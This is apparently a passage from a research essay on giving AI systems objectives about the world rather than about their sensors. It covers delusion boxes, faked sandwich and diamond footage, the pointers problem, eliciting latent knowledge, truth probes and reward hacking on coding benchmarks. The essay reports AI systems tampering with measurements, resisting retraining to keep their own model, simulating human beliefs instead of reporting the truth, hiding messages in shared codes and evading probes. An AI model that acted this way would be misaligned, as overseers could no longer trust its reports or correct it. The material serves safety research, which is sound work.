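An objective can refer to the world if the system has a model of the world and the objective scores states of that model. Sensor readings then count only as evidence about those states, so the system gains less by fooling its sensors. But the designers have to find what they care about inside the model, and the model may not contain it. Two models must share a variable under certain conditions, but much of what people value may not meet those conditions.

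### Scoring states of a model

The value learner that Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* starts with many possible utility functions and a probability for each. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

The first sum runs over every possible future history h, and the second over every utility function U. The agent scores each future using the probabilities it would assign to the utility functions if that future happened.

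Suppose a drone is bringing a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and delivering it to the right place earns 1 point. If the drone guesses, it expects 0.5 points. If it phones her first, it loses 0.1 points but will learn where she is either way, so it expects 0.9. This works as long as the drone has a correct account of what her answer depends on. If the designers told it to treat any text reading "I'm at home" as proof that she is there, it could send itself that text, fly to her home and expect the full point.

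In one of Hibbard's two examples of model-based utility, the environment contains a single bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent gets a point whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It can overwrite its observations with a delusion box, as in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. An agent that watches the bit is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations can no longer observe the bit, so it averages 0.5. Showing itself a perfect series of matches would not raise its score, because its points depend on the bit in its model.

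The agent leaves the box alone because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would place no extra value on further observations. He also proved that his agents won't rewrite their utility functions to make the box attractive if they change themselves only when the change is strictly better by their current standards, and if nothing in the environment can read or alter their programs.

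In his other example, the agent's goal depends on a bit it never observes. It observes two other bits, which usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two bits have only four combined values, so they can't produce this cycle by themselves, and the agent infers a third bit. The designers had defined the goal in advance as matching the one variable that the agent doesn't observe. This description works because the learned model contains exactly one such variable, and it would be ambiguous if there were two.

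A goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, which Hibbard also mentions, needs a description that identifies both the man and his health in whatever model the agent learns. The model must also be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

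### The sandwich, the picture and the delusion box

Designers of such agents still have to supply the three parts that Taylor and colleagues found missing: the type of a world state, a prior over utility functions, and a value-learning model. The value-learning model links goals and events to observations, for instance by giving the chance that someone who wants lunch will press a button when it arrives. With all three parts, the ideal agent is straightforward to define. Taylor and colleagues credit Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter with progress on the value-learning model in 2016, but the first two parts remained open. Everitt and Hutter showed that an agent can in some cases treat its reward signal as evidence about the utility function.

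Objectives that refer to the world itself are hard to specify. Suppose designers train a system to put food in a room. They give it readings from a camera and a scale, and someone presses a button whenever there is food. The system could produce all three signals without any food by holding a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button. More sensors would help only until the system learned to fool those too.

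Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing states of the system's model instead. Someone puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record the state G that the model is in. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of features, and the utility of a state s is

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖

This is zero if s and G have the same features, and it falls as their features become more different. The designers want φ to separate real sandwiches from fakes, so they choose features that predict future observations well, whatever the system does next. In this simplified version, each feature is 1 if the system would observe what a real sandwich produces and 0 if it wouldn't.

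| State | Camera, current angle | Scale | Camera, new angle | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picture and rock | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Delusion box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty room, just before the delusion box | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

The system's model predicts that moving the camera would expose the picture, so the picture and the rock score worse than a real sandwich. In the third case, the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world that looks right from every angle. The features and the utility are therefore the same as for a real sandwich.

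Taylor and colleagues suggest that requiring features to change slowly might help. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it can still look at the empty table, so its features are 1.73 away from those of G. If the features can move by at most 0.5 in one step, they will still be at least 1.23 away just after it enters. The virtual sandwich then scores worse than the real one.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a sketch. With a limit of 0.5, the features could still reach G in four steps, so the designers need something else to keep them where they are. Delivering a real sandwich also changes the features, so too strict a limit would prevent the system from recognising that it had succeeded. A model that remembered unplugging the camera could tell the two cases apart. But if the designers train the model only to predict future observations, the training does not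 reward keeping a memory that no longer helps predict them.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal as a reward function that takes the agent's belief state as input. In a learned model, a belief state may be a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model. One model might represent a 90 per cent chance that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same, it will reward the retrained agent for believing the room is dirty.

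The agent's response to this depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues make two claims, both of which assume a fixed reward function and a predictive model that is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Claim 8 concerns an agent that takes into account that its future self will use a different model to choose actions. Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model. It can foresee that retraining would lead it to make rooms dirty, so it has a reason to resist retraining, even if the new model would be more accurate.

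An agent that plans as if it will always use its current model has no instrumental goal to influence that model (Claim 9), so it has no such reason to resist retraining. The designers still have to update the reward function whenever they retrain the model.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the second design solves the input-tampering problem only if the reward function accurately determines from the belief state whether the task is done. Otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. Observations must also reveal progress on the task at least sometimes. In the grid with fake diamonds, a fifth fake clears the agent's view, so keeping track of the real diamond helps a model predict future observations. If the fakes were permanent, it would help much less.

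Since a belief state contains no information that the history lacks, a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. The same is true of Hibbard's utility functions, as he notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). But belief states are more compact than histories and still contain everything the agent uses to plan.

### When the AI's model lacks what people value

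Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models of the world. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the true values of these variables, not just their estimates. Someone who hopes a missing person is living happily somewhere may never find out, but she still wants it to be true.

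Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She gives low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but she doesn't notice killings that never reach the news. The AI may conclude that she objects only to killings that get reported.

Watching her behaviour doesn't solve this. If her utility u depends on a latent variable z, she chooses actions by the average E[u(z) | h], where h is everything she has seen and done. Someone who cared only about that average, and not about z, would behave exactly the same way. The same averaging that let designers replace a hidden reward with the observable history reward R̂(h) therefore makes it impossible to tell from her behaviour which of the two she wants.

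The AI then has to choose between her model and its own. Its predictions may be poor if it uses hers, but its own may not contain the variable she cares about, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in her model.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, distinguishes this mismatch between ontologies from four related problems. First, people can't evaluate complicated options well enough for an AI to just adopt their verdicts. Second, designers need a short instruction that directs the AI towards human values without describing them all. Third, the same behaviour is consistent with many different sets of values, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Fourth, an AI that is still learning what people want may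 have an incentive to change what they want.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI might model all the links between the symptoms and have no variable for depression. It shouldn't convince people that depression is cured, and it would do poor work if it used people's cruder model.

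Wentworth favours translating between the two models. Demski thinks a good translation may not exist, and proposes that the AI use whatever model people would expect to track depression most accurately. Most of us would trust an outstanding psychiatrist's diagnosis over our own, even if we couldn't follow her theory. Demski's standard is that people expect the AI's estimates to track the truth. If the estimates had to agree with people's own instead, the AI could meet the standard by deceiving them.

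In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the post treats the person's model as fixed, although people learn. She suggests defining the reward on a coarse model that leaves many details open. Each hypothesis about the world would come with a map from its own states to those of the coarse model, so the reward would apply whichever hypothesis is true. She also wants the AI to start from the person's prior beliefs, so that the person would consider its actions reasonable. The AI could still do better than the person because it has other sensors and access to a computer.

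Other commenters thought the problem was smaller than it looked. One asked why the problem wouldn't disappear once an AI understands what people mean by their words, as language models now mostly do. Wentworth replied that the AI also has to act on that meaning, so the designers must know which of its internal variables to connect to the objective. Another commenter pointed out that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect her family.

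In Demski's version of the ghost example, which is harder to dismiss, people justify honesty, hard work and not killing relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might keep all, some or none of these values. They wouldn't trust their first reaction, so an AI that predicted it perfectly could still be wrong about what they would want after careful thought.

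### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

An AI can face the same problem by itself when it replaces its model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal may no longer be defined.

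His solution is a map m from states of the new model to states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so m(s₀ | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s₀. The utility of a new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ m(s₀ | s) · U_old(s₀)

To find m, the method also uses a second map in the opposite direction. The method translates a state in the new model into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back. It adjusts both maps until these indirect predictions are as close as possible to the new model's direct predictions, and until each model can also be used to imitate the other's predictions about the sensors.

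De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search, and the last column applies that map to a goal de Blanc didn't consider.

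| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over perfectly because the right end looks and behaves the same in both models. The second goal becomes partly ambiguous, and the method resolves the ambiguity by averaging, whether or not the designers would want that.

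De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also matches states by how they behave, so it can't distinguish a real sandwich from a virtual one if both lead to the same predictions.

### Variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concept, without seeing that model. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each model includes a latent variable. The result involves three conditions:

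- Under agreement, both models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- Under mediation, each latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so for anyone who knows its value, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Under redundancy, X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that agreement holds and that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

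To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so she can compute it from X₁ or from X₂ and always get the same answer. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are the two answers. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can always be a function of whichever he chooses only if it satisfies redundancy.

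For example, suppose a floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and two dirt detectors are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently. Alice's latent is the state of the floor. Bob's model leaves out the floor and includes only an 82 per cent chance that the second detector agrees with the first. Both models make the same predictions, because the detectors are both right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent of the time. Alice's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, since one detector isn't enough to determine the state of the floor, and she can't find it in Bob's model.

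Suppose there are two groups of a hundred such detectors. The majority reading in each group is almost certainly correct, so redundancy nearly holds. Any model that explains why the two groups agree must then contain the state of the floor, at least approximately.

The theorem allows for such approximations. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

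Temperature is a more useful case. Any moderately large piece of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature of the whole, and given that temperature, distant pieces are nearly independent. An agent that replaced its theory of gases could therefore expect to find temperature in the new one if the new theory made the same predictions about the pieces and explained why they are related.

Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers looking inside neural networks find many concepts that people recognise. But a natural latent doesn't always exist, and people may value things that aren't natural latents. For example, someone may want a stain under a desk gone, but if the stain leaves no trace anywhere else, it doesn't meet the redundancy condition.

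Sensor tampering also remains a problem. If the observables are sensor readings, a natural latent is a function of those readings, so it has the same value for a clean floor and a perfect fake. If a robot could tape over all two hundred detectors, the feature common to the two groups would be "clean or taped over". The observables can instead be parts of the world that no sensor measures, like the pieces of gas, but then Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about those parts.

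The theorem also doesn't identify where to look in a system's model. A 2026 theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model even if they see only part of their environment, but it doesn't identify where to look either. Designers who want to reward a clean floor would still have to find the variable that represents it, perhaps by training a reporter to read it out.

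## Can the system be made to report what its sensors do not show?

Designers can sometimes get a system to report facts that its sensors don't show. Researchers have recovered concealed answers from language models by reading the models' internal activity. But nobody has found a training method that guarantees honest answers where people can't check them. Answers that match what people would believe can score just as well in training as answers that match the system's internal information.

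Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief leaves with the real one.

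To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the picture into account. In this sense, its internal calculations contain the information that the camera no longer shows the vault. In a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

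A reliable reporter would give designers an objective that depends on the diamond itself, even when all the sensors would read the same without it. The objective would still be observable, because a computer could calculate it from the history and the predictor. The reporter would also solve part of the pointers problem by finding whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond in ours.

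### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple cases where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted footage.

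| What happens | Footage shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data includes only cases like the first two, since people can't label the third correctly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it predicts the mistakes too.

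*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that correct labels aren't enough. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that favor one kind of reporter on other grounds, such as its internal structure. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the mismatched ontologies that most worry Christiano and colleagues.

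### Three training strategies and their counterexamples

One strategy is to hold out some sensors. The designers install extra cameras and microphones whose readings the predictor never has to predict, and show those readings to the people who label the training cases. The labelers will then notice some tricks that the main camera misses. But if the predictor can work out where the extra sensors are, the reporter can estimate their readings and simulate a person who has seen all of them. The reporter would then approve any plan that fools all the sensors at once. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that further experiments may not help after the tampering, just as moving the camera can't expose the virtual sandwich in a delusion box.

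Using better-informed people to label cases runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the person who labels a case also planned the theft, using one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of. An observer would probably miss the theft, so a reporter that simulates the observer would get the label wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws would get it right, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

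A second strategy is to penalise complexity, measured by the reporter's size, but this can fail when the predictor is very large. The penalty is meant to favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because translating between two descriptions seems simpler than modelling how people reason about the whole scene. Say the model of human reasoning takes up 1 gigabyte. A direct translator might take up a tenth of that if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but 10 gigabytes if it represents the world as fields and particles. In the second case, the penalty would favour the simulator, whose size depends only on how people reason and so doesn't grow with the predictor.

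Designers can also reward answers that vary with the predictor's state. If two plans lead to identical footage but only one keeps the diamond, the simulator gives the same answer for both and the translator doesn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals submitted in early 2022, describes a reporter that earns this reward with answers that don't depend on whether the diamond is still there. The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the footage would think there was a 5 per cent chance of a hidden theft, the reporter answers "stolen" in 5 per cent of such cases, and an arbitrary detail of the predictor's state determines which ones.

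Several entrants tried to fix this by requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be much less useful. But the reporter and the second AI could share a code that hides information in answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to the better versions of this proposal because breaking them took an additional pessimistic assumption.

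### Whether the worst case is the right test

These counterexamples come from a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for any possible world where that strategy produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that such a world is likely, but the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong and the system has the information to answer correctly.

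Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method that works for systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. The standard also lets them test many ideas on paper. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

A method may still work on the systems people build even if it has a known counterexample. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, argue that average-case success would be enough for much of what we need. When an AI runs a power plant, for instance, the likely failures are concrete, such as buying electricity instead of generating it or hacking the meters, and anyone with untampered measurements would soon notice them. If a detector catches most of the tampering, training can keep reducing the rest.

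This argument works for mistakes that people can survive and correct. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker where a single action could be disastrous, because a detector that is reliable on average may fail in those cases. The worst-case standard is therefore too strict for judging whether a reporter is useful, but it is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on one when an action cannot be undone.

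### Early experiments

Roger and colleagues based a data set of short Python programs on the vault. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run some code, and three measurements check whether the shiniest object, the hardest object and the printed contents of the list look right. In some programs the robber removes the diamond but all three checks still pass, for example because a hard rock passes the hardness check and the other two checks have been rewritten.

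The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to predict the measurements. They then looked for ways to separate real successes from fake ones without telling the model which untrusted programs had kept the diamond. They had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were fakes. Failed tampering often leaves the measurements inconsistent, so one technique was to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise inconsistent cases. They hoped it would also flag successful tampering.

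Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the techniques came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in another that they fell well short. Three of the techniques also helped on stories about an AI that has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditors, but they were far from perfect. On a fourth data set, where the task was to tell whether computer functions that passed their tests were correct, nothing beat the simple baselines. This may be because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in that data set.

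Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when a question contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In the addition task, the models accept a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high. Asked whether 23 + 45 = 78, a model answers no for Alice and yes for Bob.

On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe trained only on them could learn to detect either. In the models' middle layers, it mostly learned the correct answer. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the truth. In the hardest test, the researchers trained the probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest, and it closed 75 per cent. In that test, a true statement scored higher than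 a false one a little under 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is encouraging because the probe usually learned the good rule, even though the training data also fit a bad one. But the researchers had taught the models the correct answers, and Bob's errors followed simple rules. A system that understands the vault better than any person would be a harder test.

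Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method gives a model each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. A probe assigns these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Across six models and ten data sets, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

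Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this structure isn't unique to truth, because any yes-or-no property of a question fits it perfectly. For example, suppose p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms are then always zero.

The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training produces. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. When the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Such a probe is close to the human simulator because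 it detects what someone believes instead of what is true.

### What has changed since

Later work has mostly tested whether probes trained with labels transfer to new kinds of question, and the results are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks had little in common and didn't transfer reliably. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

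Part of the disagreement may come from which layers researchers probe. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on some early layers are almost perfect on simple statements but give reversed answers when the statement contains "not". The problem disappears in the middle layers.

What a probe learns also depends on its training examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) compared published probes with a classifier that saw only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on Spanish translations, against 0.49 for the classifier. But when the training statements were only about larger numbers and the test was about smaller ones, the probe scored 0.07 on a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 on one with 70 billion. A score of 0.07 means that the smaller model's probe was nearly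 always wrong, as it would be if it had learned to detect whether the first number is larger, a rule that fits every training example.

Other researchers have tested models that deliberately hide something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gave a model a second, honest persona that comments on its behaviour. On a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its reward and conceal that it was doing so, the persona detected the exploits with 96 per cent accuracy, although it probably relied partly on shortcuts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* similarly aims to bring out what a model knows about an ideal evaluator.

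*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a police technique that checks whether a suspect reacts more strongly to the true detail of a crime than to invented ones. The method takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when honest, and measures how the model's internal state at the correct option differs from its state at the wrong ones. On new questions, the method picks the option where this difference is strongest.

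Even when eight models were instructed to give wrong answers, the method identified the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On questions that the models couldn't answer, its accuracy was 28 to 40 per cent. Accuracy fell to about that level when other training had removed the knowledge, so the method can help distinguish a model that is withholding knowledge from one that lacks it. The signal also affects behaviour, since adding it to a wrong option made one model choose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random signals.

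Compared with the unsupervised probes, these methods are much better evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal what the model conceals. But the researchers already knew every answer, and each concerned something people understand. The experiments therefore don't show what a reporter would do in the third row of the vault table, where no person could have supplied the label.

### What a reliable reporter would leave unsolved

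A perfect translator can report only what the system knows. If a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy that will look the same on camera forever, the predictor may not need to keep track of which one is there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* counts an answer as honest if the system assigns it the highest probability, so an honest answer can be wrong. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable system's honest answers are also true, but only if the system is in a position to work out the answer.

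People also have to be able to ask the question. Christiano and colleagues limit their goal to questions that already have a clear meaning for us. They illustrate an unclear case with someone who believes that a bad vapour called miasma causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, she might ask whether there was miasma in the room. An AI that knows about viruses has no concept that exactly matches miasma. It should probably say yes if the guests infected one another and no if somebody poisoned them, but the meaning of her question isn't clear enough to determine the answer.

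They think that clear questions might be enough for us to use powerful AI safely. If we can find out whether we are alive, well and free from interference, we can leave harder questions to our wiser future selves. This assumes that we would notice if our development went wrong. They accept that it could go wrong in many ways that we would not notice, and that such cases need a separate solution.

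Finally, a reporter is also a proxy, so its rare errors can matter a lot once a planner searches for plans the reporter approves. Suppose the reporter wrongly approves a few plans that only fake the footage. If faking the footage takes fewer resources than stopping thieves, and the planner chooses the approved plan that takes the fewest, it may lose the diamond every time.

Roger and colleagues didn't test their detectors against a system trying to evade them. Dingeto warns that a model trained to disguise what it recognises can defeat the lie detector, and cites work by Bailey and others that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero while the model kept its harmful behaviour. In the vault, the designers can protect the reporter from this disguise by training the predictor only to predict. The planner then can't change the internal activity the reporter reads, but it can still find plans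 that the reporter gets wrong.

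## How much accuracy do current AI systems give up for measurable objectives?

Current AI systems give up a lot of accuracy in software, where researchers have measured the loss most directly. About half of the AI-written changes from 2024 and 2025 that passed the tests of a popular benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software. The loss is close to zero for proofs that a computer can check. Developers can often reduce the loss by paying people to examine the AI's work more closely, so it depends partly on how much they are willing to spend.

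### Four signals and what they cost

Developers mostly train and grade language models with the four signals in this table.

| Signal | What it observes | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Whether the output is right on chosen inputs | Untested behaviour, readability, how the model got there | Very little per run, but hours to write and repair |
| Written rubric applied by a model | The text of the output, and sometimes the steps behind it | Whatever the rubric omits, and the judging model's blind spots | About a cent per reading, plus up to a week's work on the rubric |
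| Human ratings | How good the output looks | Errors the rater can't find in the time allowed | A few minutes of someone's time |
| Expert inspection | Correctness, design and fit with the rest of the project | Effects that appear later or need measuring | Minutes to hours of a specialist's time |

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that tests, model judges and human ratings all give the same score to outputs of very different quality. For example, a grader that checks only the final answer to a maths problem rewards a valid derivation and an invented one equally. Human raters tend to approve of an authoritative tone and neat formatting, so training can increase both without improving the content. Replacing the raters with a model costs less, but the trained system then learns to satisfy that model's biases.

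The figure of one cent is a rough estimate from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) for a model that reads about 10,000 tokens of an agent's work. At a setting that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs, the paper's judges caught 62 per cent of cheating runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44 per cent when they saw just its commands and the results. When a judge reads the reasoning, part of what it observes is the agent's own account of its work, which the agent could change.

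Model judges also lack knowledge that experts take for granted. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), automated reviewers wrote more comments than human reviewers but did much worse at raising the issues that mattered. In one project, a human reviewer asked for a setting to be read the same way as elsewhere in the code, a convention that an automated reviewer could not have learned from the change alone.

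Experts also have biases. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept code changes that had passed the same automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. More experienced reviewers showed no clear difference. A model trained on such ratings would partly be rewarded for writing code that looks human-written, unless developers hide who wrote the code.

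### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the model has solved the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

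One reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 59.4 per cent, they found serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name.
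- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra functions. For instance, one description covers a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.

The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark may be much lower. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that failed them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

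The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of tasks and solutions from memory. Higher scores could therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark instead of greater skill.

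OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and panels of five engineers identified 249. The engineers were more likely to notice tests that let incomplete work pass, which they considered the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

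In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. One removed task required the model to add a cache, which stores results for later use. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. Engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 tasks that an earlier audit had flagged, about two hours each. The best system solves 99.4 per cent of the 642 remaining tasks.

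That score measures how well models can satisfy well-made tests, though they may be reproducing some solutions from training. Even a correct test checks only behaviour, so the score doesn't show that the models' code is good.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards on the same code. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The five models that wrote the changes ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

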